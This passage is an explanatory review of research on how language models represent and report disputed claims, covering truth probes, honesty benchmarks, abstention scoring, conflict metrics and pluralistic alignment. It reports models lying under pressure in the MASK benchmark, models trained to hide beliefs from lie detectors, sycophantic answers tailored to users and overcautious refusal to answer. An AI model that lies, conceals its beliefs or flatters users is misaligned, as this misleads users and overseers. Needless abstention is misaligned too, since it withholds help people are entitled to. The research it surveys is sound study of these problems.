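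Language models may also have an internal signal for disagreement. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B's activations when the prompt contained conflicting information, and reported that the main patterns also appeared in a second model. But a conflict between two passages in a prompt may produce different activations from a dispute the model learned about in training.

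### What probes find on disputed claims

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, applied truth probes to politically disputed claims. They trained the probes on thousands of uncontroversial statements, without telling the model to adopt any viewpoint. Then they tested the probes on 360 statements about 12 topics, including election integrity, climate change and COVID-19. In some runs, they prompted the model to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican.

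The same probes gave different results depending on the prompt. Without a liberal or conservative prompt, a standard linear probe gave statements that liberals tend to endorse a median probability of 86% of being true. The liberal prompt raised this to 98%, and the conservative prompt lowered it to well below 50%. The results changed even more for probes of moral acceptability, which gave conservative positions median probabilities of 3% to 21% under the liberal prompt and 67% to 97% under the conservative one.

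The probes stayed highly accurate on uncontroversial statements under both prompts, although one type's accuracy fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative prompt. So changing the viewpoint mostly affected the disputed claims. If the probes measure belief, then for many of these claims the model has no single belief to report honestly. But the probes may instead detect what is true from the viewpoint the model is simulating.

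These results don't settle how models represent scientific disputes. Some of the statements are controversial only politically, such as the claim that massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 election. Another model, GPT-5-mini, predicted which side would endorse each statement. Because the probes had only two labels, they could not detect a separate signal for "disputed".

Role-play seems to affect settled facts less. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have believed some claims now known to be false. The models spoke in character, but their internal representations changed little. In one test, finetuning Llama 3.3 70B to play such figures raised the scores of falsehoods the figures would have believed by only 0.05, on a scale where typical false claims score 0 and typical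 true ones score 1. Training that made the same model broadly misaligned raised the scores of some harmful falsehoods by 0.28. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that the probes behind these scores may track how likely a statement is to appear in text rather than whether the model believes it.

### How firmly a model holds an answer

Two models can give the same probability from very different amounts of evidence. Suppose one observer has seen 7 heads in 10 coin tosses and another has seen 70 in 100. If both began with no preference, they should give the next toss a (k + 1)/(n + 2) probability of heads, where k is the number of heads and n the number of tosses. Their predictions are 67% and 70%. After ten tails in a row, the predictions become 36% and 63%.

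Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this idea to test nine open models in *Same Answer, Different Future*. They gave each model 64 tosses, either as a full list or as a count, then added new tosses to see how far its estimate moved. An ideal observer would give the original evidence the weight of 64 tosses in either form. Across the models, its weight was 20 to 53 tosses as a list and 9 to 151 as a count. Larger models were no closer to 64. But when a reasoning step first wrote the counts into the context, the weight was 58 to 67 tosses in both forms.

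The researchers conclude that models hold an answer without its evidence, and work out the evidence again from the text they are given. If this also applies to what models learn in training, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 70% may have no record of whether that figure came from ten documents or a hundred. The experiment used only coin tosses described in the prompt, so it can't confirm this.

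A belief's firmness may also depend on what else the model accepts. A model may support "Oslo is in Norway" as strongly as "Paris is in France", but the Oslo claim is less secure if the model also considers "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) measures a belief's stability by taking other claims the model doesn't reject and finding the share under which it would still hold the belief. If it would still hold the belief under 176 of 200 such claims, the belief's stability is 0.88.

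Dies and colleagues used the cities, medicines and word meanings from the *Trilemma* study. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs changed more under repeated challenge than more stable beliefs with similar probabilities. Probes also gave roughly coherent probabilities, which is some evidence that models meet the second of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. Dies and colleagues treat "neither" as suspended belief, but that term better describes someone who has heard both sides than someone who has never heard of Staakess.

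Even a model's beliefs about basic facts can change. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) describes adversarial conversations about science, history, geography, biology and mathematics, in which every model tested eventually abandoned its position.

### Are models indifferent to truth?

Some philosophers doubt that the concept of belief applies to language models. In 2024, Hicks and colleagues argued that the models do not aim to produce either true or false statements. Their training supports this view, since log loss rewards accurate prediction of text and preference training rewards what raters like. Unlike an indifferent speaker, a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. If models are indifferent in this sense, they can say false things without lying and true things without being honest.

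Murray Shanahan made a similar argument, that a basic language model doesn't really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a system's goal does not determine how it reaches that goal. Evolution favoured humans who reproduced successfully, yet humans track the truth in some areas because doing so is useful. Recognising true statements could likewise help a model predict text.

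Probes provide evidence that models track truth to some extent. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 classifier that used activations from the middle of Llama-3-8B to separate unambiguous true and false statements with 94% accuracy. The paper concludes that a model that answers wrongly could sometimes have recognised the error. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) reports that a probe's predictions of whether a model would answer correctly were reasonably calibrated.

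But a probe may predict errors from the question alone. If every question about 2025 is too recent for the model to answer correctly, a classifier can predict the wrong answers by detecting the year. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares each probe with a classifier that uses only features of the question, such as its year, subject and length. Only the probe's advantage over that classifier is evidence of information inside the model.

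The steering experiment by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad is a stronger reply, because changing the activations also changed the output. It suggests that models use information about truth, at least for simple facts, but it doesn't show that they aim to tell the truth. A model could represent a claim as false and still output it because training rewarded that answer. So Hicks and colleagues could be right about what models aim at even if models represent what is true.

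### Separating belief from fact and honesty from accuracy

A model also needs to distinguish what someone believes from what is true. If a user says they believe cracking their knuckles causes arthritis, the model should acknowledge the belief and still correct the claim. According to Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, Suzgun and colleagues found in 2025 that models reason inconsistently about beliefs and fail to separate them from facts. This is a problem for tests that simply ask a model what it believes, since its reply may be another statement about the world rather than a report of a belief.

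*The MASK Benchmark* avoids the debate about inner states by defining a belief as a consistent answer given without pressure to lie. The researchers give the model a reason to lie about a claim, for example by asking it to write a press statement. They then ask about the same claim three times in neutral terms. For yes/no claims, they add two indirect questions. If the neutral answers are inconsistent or show a lack of knowledge, the researchers record "no belief" and don't count the first reply as a lie.

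The benchmark has 1,500 examples. Among the models in its main results, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63.0% of cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 26.6%. Models also evaded the question or had no consistent belief, so none was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Models trained with more computation held more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the percentages don't describe current chatbots.

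Later work shows how hard it is to identify a belief when a model has learned to hide it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. Detectors based on activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that had been told to lie. A detector that read the models' written reasoning was still fairly accurate, at 82% compared with 50% for guessing. But that figure is partly an artefact, because Cooney had also used the written reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. He concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

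MASK also leaves out subjective and widely debated questions, for which its definition of belief would work badly. If a belief counted only when all three neutral answers matched, a model that samples "yes" 70% of the time would appear to believe "yes" in 34% of tests, "no" in 3%, and to have no belief in the other 63%.

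## What tests can and cannot detect

Most tests of factual accuracy also leave out disputed questions. SimpleQA, for example, has 4,326 short questions, all chosen to have one indisputable answer, such as the years in which Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. This makes grading easy, but the test can't detect when a model presents a disputed claim as settled.

Suppose people ask a chatbot 1,000 questions, 800 with an agreed answer and 200 that are disputed, and it gives a flat answer to every one. If it gets the 800 right, it scores 100% on a test that follows SimpleQA's rule, because the rule excludes the disputed questions. A chatbot that gave the same 800 answers but explained the disagreement on the other 200 would get the same score.

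Other influential tests have similar limits. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten of them in 2025. GPQA and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice exams, Humanity's Last Exam compares each answer with a key, and SWE-bench checks whether a repaired program passes its tests. WildBench is an exception because it takes its prompts from real conversations and uses language models to grade the replies on a ten-point scale.

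Answer keys can also be wrong. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, cites an audit of MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam, that found errors in 6.49% of the questions on average and in 57% of a small set about virology. When the key is wrong, a model gets the point only if it gives the same wrong answer.

### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Most of these tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

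p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Nine of the ten tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". Since a wrong answer also scores 0, guessing never lowers a model's expected score, even when the model is only 1% confident. The tenth test, WildBench, could give "I don't know" some credit, but its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so an invented answer could still score higher.

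On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini was right 20.6% of the time and its GPT-5-mini 16.0%, so o4-mini ranked higher on accuracy. But o4-mini was wrong on 76.8% of the questions and GPT-5-mini on only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most questions. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was right 21.8% of the time and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the ordinary test therefore came from declining to guess.

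Kalai and colleagues argue that such scores affect the models themselves, because developers use them to choose training methods and decide which models to release. To illustrate the problem, they tested a simple way of reducing errors. A model answers each question twice, then judges whether its two answers are consistent, and declines to answer if they aren't. They ran this check on four leading models in February 2026, all of which now have successors. The table shows their SimpleQA results, with the error and abstention rates calculated from the published scores:

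| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right with check | Wrong with check | No answer with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check cut Gemini's errors by about two thirds, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would see only that it fell from 71% to 61%. The table also shows that accuracy alone is a poor way to compare models. Claude had the lowest accuracy of the four without the check but made far fewer errors than GPT-5 or Grok.

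When developers use a test for training, the habit of always answering may also spread to other tasks. Ravikumar describes a 2026 study by Yin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on maths problems made models more likely to call software tools that weren't available, even though the training involved no tools. Ravikumar thinks the training taught the models to produce an answer every time.

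### A penalty for wrong answers

To remove the incentive to guess, Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for errors. The test chooses a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0, so the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points:

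| Confidence | Expected score without a penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 | Better choice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 | Answer |

Some human exams have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the penalty in each question, which they call an open rubric. A model could then guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high, and a single model could be best at every threshold. They suggest adding open rubrics to existing tests because developers and the public give little attention to separate hallucination tests.

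When the four models were told they would lose 1 point for an error, the consistency check improved every model's score. GPT-5's, for example, rose from 0.18 to 0.30. A developer who used this score would therefore have a reason to adopt the check. Without the check, all four models scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them.

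Some evaluations already penalise errors. Kalai and colleagues cite the "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which subtracts one point for each wrong answer. Ravikumar reports that an index by Jackson and colleagues (2025) uses the same penalty, and that only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero. A one-point penalty makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence. That threshold may suit a quiz, but it is too low for a question about a lift's maximum load.

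Stating the penalty also makes a test less realistic, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it has to be. A model could do well when the penalty is stated and still guess when a user asks an ordinary question.

### Whether models follow the stated threshold

A model may also abstain because the prompt mentions abstaining, without comparing its confidence with the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this on 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters), using short trivia questions with known answers.

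When the prompt stated a threshold of 75%, the models declined to answer 20% of the questions on average. Moon then added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or the words "I abstain", and the rate rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models more cautious, but their abstention rate fell by 0.8 percentage points.

Without the line, the higher threshold reduced abstention by 5.5 points. Some models declined a question at a low threshold but answered it at a higher one, which no consistent rule could produce if the model's confidence stayed the same. For one model, this happened on up to 40% of the questions.

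The models might have failed because they didn't know how confident they were. To rule this out, Moon showed them one of their own answers and told them how likely it was to be correct. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, a model should give it when the threshold is 50% and withhold it when the threshold is 90%. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following this rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

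Moon also tried having software outside the model decide whether to give the model's answer. The software estimates how likely the answer is to be right and withholds it if the estimate is below the threshold, so a higher threshold never leads to more answers. This method clearly beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 50%. But when Moon calibrated the estimate on one collection of trivia and used it on another, the method did worse than the line at 75%. It therefore depends on having similar questions whose answers are already known.

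Moon worked alone and tested small models, so the results may not hold for leading chatbots. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the confidence required to answer rose, but they remained overconfident. Larger models can also be too cautious. According to Moon, a 2026 study by Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when it needed only 10% confidence to answer. A high abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that a model is weighing its confidence as instructed.

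### Declining to answer or reporting a disagreement

The penalty works only for questions with an answer key. If the question is whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, a grader can't decide whether "yes" should gain one point or lose three. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because the formula depends on the probability that an answer is right, and nobody can check that probability without an agreed answer.

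The penalty also doesn't reward a model for describing a disagreement. Suppose a test did include a question about the minimum wage. One model replies "I don't know", and another says that economists disagree and explains why their studies reach different results. If the grader counts every reply without a definite answer as an abstention, both models score zero, although the second reply is far more useful.

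The consistency check has the same problem. Suppose a model answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, and the check requires two independent answers to match. The model will then give a flat "yes" in 49% of cases, give a flat "no" in 9%, and decline to answer in the other 42%. A reader can't tell from any of these results that the claim is disputed.

Kalai and colleagues accept that right, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete categories, since models can also hedge, omit a doubtful detail or ask a question. Ravikumar separates declining because of low confidence from giving a partial answer with context. He proposes a separate score for declining but leaves partial answers as an open problem. A good reply about the minimum wage would be a partial answer of this kind.

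AbstentionBench, a 2025 test by Kirichenko and colleagues, comes closer to testing contested claims because it measures whether models abstain, or decline to answer, when a question can't be answered. It combines 20 collections of questions. Ravikumar reports that training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in subjects that the training covered. This figure comes from only two pairs of models, so it may not hold for all reasoning models.

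Newer tests of abstention mostly check whether models respond to stated rewards and penalties. According to Moon, RiskEval (2026), for example, found that models abstained about equally often whatever the penalty. Such tests can show that a model guesses too readily. To find out whether it reports disagreements among its sources, evaluators need to compare its reply with those sources.

### Measuring whether an answer acknowledges a conflict

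*ConflictScore* proposes a measure of this kind. It measures how an answer's claims relate to the documents the model was given, not whether the answer is true, so it can be used on questions without an answer key.

A language model first splits the answer into short claims. It then compares each claim with each document separately and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. A claim counts as conflicting if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The method then computes two scores:

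CS-C = conflicting claims / all claims

CS-R = average over all claims of [contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents)]

CS-C measures the proportion of claims that face opposition, and CS-R measures how strong that opposition is. Lower scores are better for both. In the paper's example, four of an answer's six claims have documents on both sides, so CS-C is 4/6, or 0.67. CS-R is an average over all six claims, and here it is 0.38. The two claims with only supporting documents each add zero to that average. Shares of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75 for the other four would give this result, since 2.25/6 is 0.375.

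FActScore, an older measure, would give the same answer a perfect 1.0 because at least one document supports each of the six claims. It treats the documents as a single source, so the score doesn't reflect that other documents contradict four of the claims.

The method can reward a careful answer because a document counts as supporting a claim if it supports any part of that claim. When asked in September 2025 whether everyone should get vaccinated, the search chatbot Perplexity replied that vaccination was strongly recommended for everyone. Two of the four documents in the paper's illustration support that claim and two contradict it, so its share of contradicting documents is 0.5. All four documents support some part of a reply that recommends vaccination but mentions exceptions such as severe allergies, so that reply's share is 0.

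To check the labels, the researchers combined existing datasets into 2,293 examples, some with conflicting documents and some without. The examples included ambiguous names, deliberately altered facts and differing opinions. In 93.5% of the examples, Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly identified whether the documents conflicted.

### Why asking for balance barely changed the scores

The researchers then used the measure to test whether prompts can make models acknowledge conflicts. They gave three models conflicting web pages on 100 topics and asked for a three-paragraph report on each. One version of the prompt didn't mention conflict. Another asked the models to be cautious and consider all perspectives. A third gave detailed rules, such as avoiding definite claims unless the sources agreed and saying where each claim came from. The table shows the average share of conflicting claims:

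| Prompt | GPT-5.4-Mini | GPT-5.4-Nano | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of conflict | 51.3% | 52.7% | 53.9% |
| Short request for balance | 50.4% | 51.0% | 52.0% |
| Detailed rules | 50.2% | 51.2% | 55.8% |

Neither prompt lowered any model's score by more than two points, and the detailed rules made Qwen's score worse. Nachshoni and colleagues did get models to report more conflicts by adding one instruction, but they asked about the disputed point directly and checked whether the reply conveyed the conflict. The report prompts named only a general topic, and *ConflictScore* counted every claim in the report.

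The small effect may also come partly from how the method splits an answer into claims. Suppose half the documents say that minimum wages reduce employment and half say that they don't. "Studies disagree about whether minimum wages reduce employment" is one claim that every document partly supports, so CS-C and CS-R are both 0. But a report could convey the same thing in two sentences, "Study A found job losses" and "Study B found none". If the method treats these as opposing claims, half the documents contradict each one, and the report gets a CS-C of 1 and a CS-R of 0.5.

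The researchers suspect that the detailed rules had this effect, because they included an instruction to attribute each claim to its source. If so, some reports may have become more informative while their scores stayed the same or got worse. The experiment is therefore evidence that prompts don't reliably improve this score, but weaker evidence that they fail to make reports more balanced.

### When every document counts equally

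*ConflictScore* gives a conspiracy website the same weight as a scientific review. In the running example, the share of documents contradicting a flat "yes" is 0.30, but it would rise to 0.75 if the 61 copies of one press release were counted as a single source. The measure would make "yes" look better supported, even though more independent sources support "no".

Equal weighting can also reward false balance, where an answer presents a strong and a weak view as equally supported. Suppose 97 documents say that carbon dioxide is the main driver of climate change and three poor ones deny it. The correct, unqualified claim counts as conflicting, with a CS-R of 0.03. An answer saying that sources disagree could get a perfect score because each document supports part of it, even though that answer is more likely to mislead.

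CS-C also misses some obvious errors. If all the documents contradict a claim, none supports it, so the claim isn't "conflicting" under the definition and adds nothing to CS-C. CS-R detects the problem because the share of contradicting documents is 1. Anyone who uses the measure therefore needs both scores.

The majority of sources can mislead a model. In one test, the researchers let models revise their answers to TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, after seeing which claims had conflicting evidence. One question was whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore. A model first answered, correctly, that only importing and selling gum are illegal. After reading several authoritative-looking documents that contradicted this, it changed its answer and said that chewing gum itself is illegal.

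Revision still helped overall. On questions where the method found a conflict, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed five of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. The researchers also asked gpt-oss-20b to judge how trustworthy each document was before revising its answer. Its accuracy rose from 85.03% to 85.19%, too small a gain to show that the model can weigh sources reliably. The method could give documents different weights, but someone would first have to choose the weights.

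### Tests of political even-handedness

A paired-prompt test compares two answers with each other, so it needs neither an answer key nor a set of documents. To test for political bias, evaluators send a model two requests that differ mainly in their political direction, such as one for an essay in favour of a higher minimum wage and one for an essay against it. They compare the length, quality and number of caveats, and check whether the model refuses only one of the requests. OpenAI published an evaluation of political bias in October 2025, and Anthropic published one in November.

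Asking a model to argue both sides of a question can expose bias that a single answer would hide. For example, a model may write three strong paragraphs in favour of a higher minimum wage, which look reasonable on their own, but only one half-hearted paragraph against it. Comparing the two answers can also show whether post-training has damaged the model's ability to argue one side, as the one-sided training by Dierking and colleagues did.

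But equal treatment doesn't establish that either answer is accurate. Two essays can be equally fluent and both cite invented studies. On a settled question, such as whether carbon dioxide drives climate change, a model should treat the two sides differently if it is asked for the facts. Rewarding equal treatment is therefore reasonable in a test that includes only disputes about values, but may encourage false balance if the test also includes settled facts.

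A sycophantic model can pass as well. Suppose a model tells people who lean towards "yes" that the answer is yes, and tells everyone else that it is no. If both replies are equally warm and detailed, evaluators who compare only their quality will find no bias, even though each user gets a one-sided answer. Evaluators can detect this only if they also check whether the replies contradict each other.

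### How reliable AI judges are on disputed claims

Many of these tests depend on language models to grade thousands of replies. On questions with known answers, AI judges can be very reliable. In Moon's study, a Qwen model agreed with checked labels on 97.1% of 240 randomly chosen replies, compared with 83.8% for a simple program that looked for matching words. One of the two raters behind those labels was a Claude model, so the labels weren't purely human judgement. Moon reached a different verdict on two of the study's main hypotheses when using the simple program instead.

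AI judges are less reliable on disputed claims. *ConflictScore* includes 434 examples from ConflictingQA, a set of controversial questions and web pages that Wan and colleagues collected. Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly judged whether there was a conflict in 91.7% of them. However, 355 of the examples contained a conflict, so a program that always answered "conflict" would have been right 81.8% of the time. Gemini wrongly found a conflict in about one in six of the examples that had none.

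These figures may also overstate how well AI judges agree with people, because two language models helped check which side the ConflictingQA pages took. The test therefore partly measures whether one AI system agrees with others.

One of Gemini's errors shows why a correct label can be hard to define. The claim was that cats can truly understand human emotions. The document mentioned research suggesting that they may, said experts disagreed, and concluded that no scientific evidence supported the idea that cats can read people's thoughts or emotions. The official label was "support" and Gemini's output was "contradict", but a careful reader could defend either.

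The researchers examined 50 errors in detail, about a third of the total. They blamed 28 on wrong or outdated labels, 11 on documents that contradicted themselves, six on faulty reasoning by the judge, and five on confusion between people or things. The judge was therefore better than its score suggests. But these counts combine all the datasets, so they don't show how many of the errors on controversial questions were really mistakes in the labels.

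Even a perfect score on this task would show only that the judge can say how a document relates to a claim. Grading a chatbot's answer about the minimum wage is harder, because the judge also has to decide whether the answer fairly describes the strength of each side, and its training may have given it a preferred side. Two AI judges that learned from similar text may share that preference, so their agreement is weak evidence that a grade is neutral. Wording may also influence them, since the reward models described earlier, which are AI judges too, tended to give hedged answers lower scores.

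### Why an answer won

A test of outputs records a model's answer, but many different causes can produce it. A flat "yes" may come from the 70 documents in the training text, from 61 copies of one press release, from raters who preferred confident answers, or from a search that returned only pages supporting it. All these answers would get the same grade, although each problem needs a different fix.

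A balanced answer is just as hard to interpret. The evidence may really be mixed, or the model may have learned to write "experts disagree" whenever a question sounds political. Careful wording can also come before an invented answer. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT what "PGGB" stands for, it began by saying that the letters can have different meanings depending on context, then wrongly gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common.

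Evaluators can learn more by changing one thing at a time. Moon discovered how little the threshold mattered only by varying it on the same questions. Evaluators could test disputed claims in a similar way, by giving a model ten documents that split five to five and then ten that split nine to one, with studies of equal quality. If the phrase "the evidence is mixed" appears in both answers, the model probably gives balanced answers whatever the documents show. If the wording changes to match the documents, the model is responding to the evidence in the prompt.

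This method doesn't work for what a model learned in training, because evaluators can't remove 60 documents from a finished model's training text. *When the Wrong Key Wins* could isolate the effect of repetition only by retraining the same model with different frequencies. Karouzos and colleagues could trace the loss of variety in Olmo 3 because its developers had published the model at each stage of training. People who can only send questions to a commercial chatbot can't retrain it or compare its training stages.

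## How a model could answer a contested question

When someone asks whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, a chatbot can answer in at least six ways. These invented samples show the form of each answer, and their economic claims are only placeholders:

| Form | Sample answer |
|---|---|
| Single verdict | "Yes, it reduces employment." |
| Verdict with stated confidence | "Probably. I'd put the chance at about 60%." |
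| Survey of positions | "Some economists find job losses, mainly after large increases. Others compare neighbouring regions and find almost none. Most of the recent studies find small effects." |
| Conditional answer | "A small rise in a high-wage city probably costs few jobs. A large rise in a low-wage region could cost many." |
| Question back to the user | "Which country do you mean, and how large an increase?" |
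| Abstention | "I don't know." |

### What each form costs the reader

When claims conflict because one source is wrong, a single verdict works best. Someone who asks whether immigration to the UK peaked at about 944,000 a year needs to know that this was the figure for net migration. A survey of what politicians have said about it would only make that correction harder to find. A single verdict on the minimum wage is just as quick to read, but the reader doesn't learn that economists disagree.

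A model can usefully state its confidence when the evidence is unsettled, because this warns the reader not to rely too heavily on the verdict. But a figure like "60%" doesn't show why the answer is in doubt. The studies may be weak, good studies may conflict, or the answer may be yes in some places and no in others. A reader who knew which of these applied could wait for better research, compare the studies or tell the model where they live.

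A survey of positions suits disputes about values, as well as research questions on which specialists disagree. It takes longer to read and leaves the reader to weigh the positions. Including the support for each position makes them easier to weigh, but the reader still can't tell whether the model has left out a position.

Conditional answers suit questions that are ambiguous or whose answers vary with time or place. They can also clarify a dispute about values by showing which assumption leads to which conclusion. For example, a model could say that people who think cost should never deter anyone from treatment will probably oppose prescription charges, while people who think patients should contribute if they can afford to may support charges with exemptions. But the number of cases grows quickly with each condition. Three unknown details with two possibilities each produce eight cases,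 so the model has to choose the conditions that matter most.

When the answer depends on one detail that the user knows, the model can ask for it instead of listing every case. But asking delays the answer, and some users will leave without one. For prescription charges in the UK, a sentence covering all four nations is quicker than first asking where the user lives. Asking doesn't help when studies disagree, because the user can't resolve the dispute either.

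Abstaining makes sense when the model lacks knowledge and a wrong answer could do harm. But the reader then misses anything useful the model could have said. Someone who hears only "I don't know" may also keep looking for a settled answer that doesn't exist.

Referring the user to a professional is a partial form of abstention. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues studied how 14 models responded when a user challenged their answers in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026). The models deferred to an outside expert or source in 57% of replies about health advice and 49% of replies about legal advice, compared with 6% of replies to factual questions. A referral to a doctor is much less useful to someone who can't see one soon.

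A model can also combine forms of answer. If a user asks whether the payment to asylum seekers is high enough, the model could state the weekly amount as a fact and then survey the views on what a country owes asylum seekers.

### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a model to represent people's differing values and perspectives: Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism.

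An Overton pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if someone can verify it conclusively or if the overwhelming majority of people from varied backgrounds would agree with it. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. If W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers to question x, the model's output M(x) should satisfy

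M(x) = W(x)

To find the set of reasonable positions, evaluators could survey people, group their replies by meaning and drop the groups with too little support. They could then score a model on recall, the share of reasonable positions that it included, and precision, the share of its positions that were reasonable. If the set contains five positions, and a model presents four of them plus one unreasonable one, its recall and precision are both 4/5.

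A weakness of the definition is that an answer can count as reasonable just because it is popular. If enough people in a population denied that carbon dioxide is the main driver of climate change, a model would have to present their view as a reasonable answer. Sorensen and colleagues allow for further restrictions on what counts as reasonable and warn that a badly defined set of reasonable answers can lead to false balance. To address this, they suggest stating the support or certainty for each answer, but note that models at the time struggled to do so.

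A steerable pluralistic model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies, such as a culture, a political tradition or a value. A user could ask it to assess prescription charges first as a libertarian and then as a socialist. Somebody still has to decide which perspectives to allow. Broad labels can also produce stereotypes, since the people they describe often disagree.

Steering resembles sycophancy in that the answer changes with the user. But a user who requests a perspective knows that the answer is partial. If the software infers the user's politics from earlier conversations and adopts them without saying so, the user does not know this.

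A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population do:

P_model(answer | question) ≈ P_population(answer | question)

Such a model is useful to researchers who want to simulate a survey before they run it. It is much less useful to someone who asks a question only once, because they get one side at random. Developers of a general chatbot would also have to choose which population the model should reflect, because economists, British adults and all internet users would divide differently on the minimum wage.

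### How far models achieve them

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that each kind of pluralism requires different evidence. To test Overton pluralism, evaluators need a validated set of viewpoints. To test steerability, they have to check that an answer faithfully represents the requested perspective and hasn't merely changed. To test distributional pluralism, they need estimates of how often people give each answer. If 70% of 1,000 randomly chosen people say "yes", the margin of error is about three percentage points.

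*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2024 argument that ordinary training is compatible with Overton pluralism because longer answers typically include a few different perspectives. Such answers may still leave out many reasonable perspectives. Sadi and colleagues had raters judge whether answers to opinion questions were balanced, which is a weaker requirement than covering every reasonable position.

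An answer that matches the requested perspective can be misleading evidence of steerability. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) examined how well models follow the decision policies of different organisations. In one domain, models reached similar accuracy in their final decisions even though they differed greatly in how closely their decision process followed the policy, so testing the decisions alone would have missed this difference. Similarly, a model might give the conclusions expected of a libertarian for reasons that no libertarian would accept.

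Preference training tends to reduce distributional pluralism, as Slocum and colleagues found, but the usual measures can make the loss look small. One of the measures Sorensen and colleagues suggest is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 0.693 for distributions with no answers in common. If 70% of a population says "yes" and a model says "yes" 99.3% of the time, the divergence is only about 0.10, even though the model almost never gives the minority's answer. Evaluators therefore need to report the frequencies as well as the score.

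### Making a model present several positions

Sorensen and colleagues suggest taking several samples from a model and training it to combine them into one answer. This works only if the samples differ. In the running example, a base model that says "no" 30% of the time has an 83% chance of producing at least one "no" in five samples. After preference training raises the probability of "yes" to 99.3%, that chance falls to about 3%, and the model would need 99 samples for an even chance of producing a "no". Developers would do better to ask explicitly for opposing views or to sample from the base model.

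Another approach gives each community its own model. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such system from 2024, Modular Pluralism, in which a general model works with several community-specific models and another model merges their outputs into one summary. The merging model can drop a view, just as a chatbot can drop a retrieved passage. The 2026 paper proposes using reinforcement learning to train a single small model to write several perspectives itself. This removes the separate summary step, but the reward then determines which perspectives the model learns to include.

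Simpler methods can also help, such as instructing models to point out conflicts, as Nachshoni and colleagues found. However, asking models for balance in *ConflictScore* had little effect on that test's scores.

### When an answer shows too much disagreement

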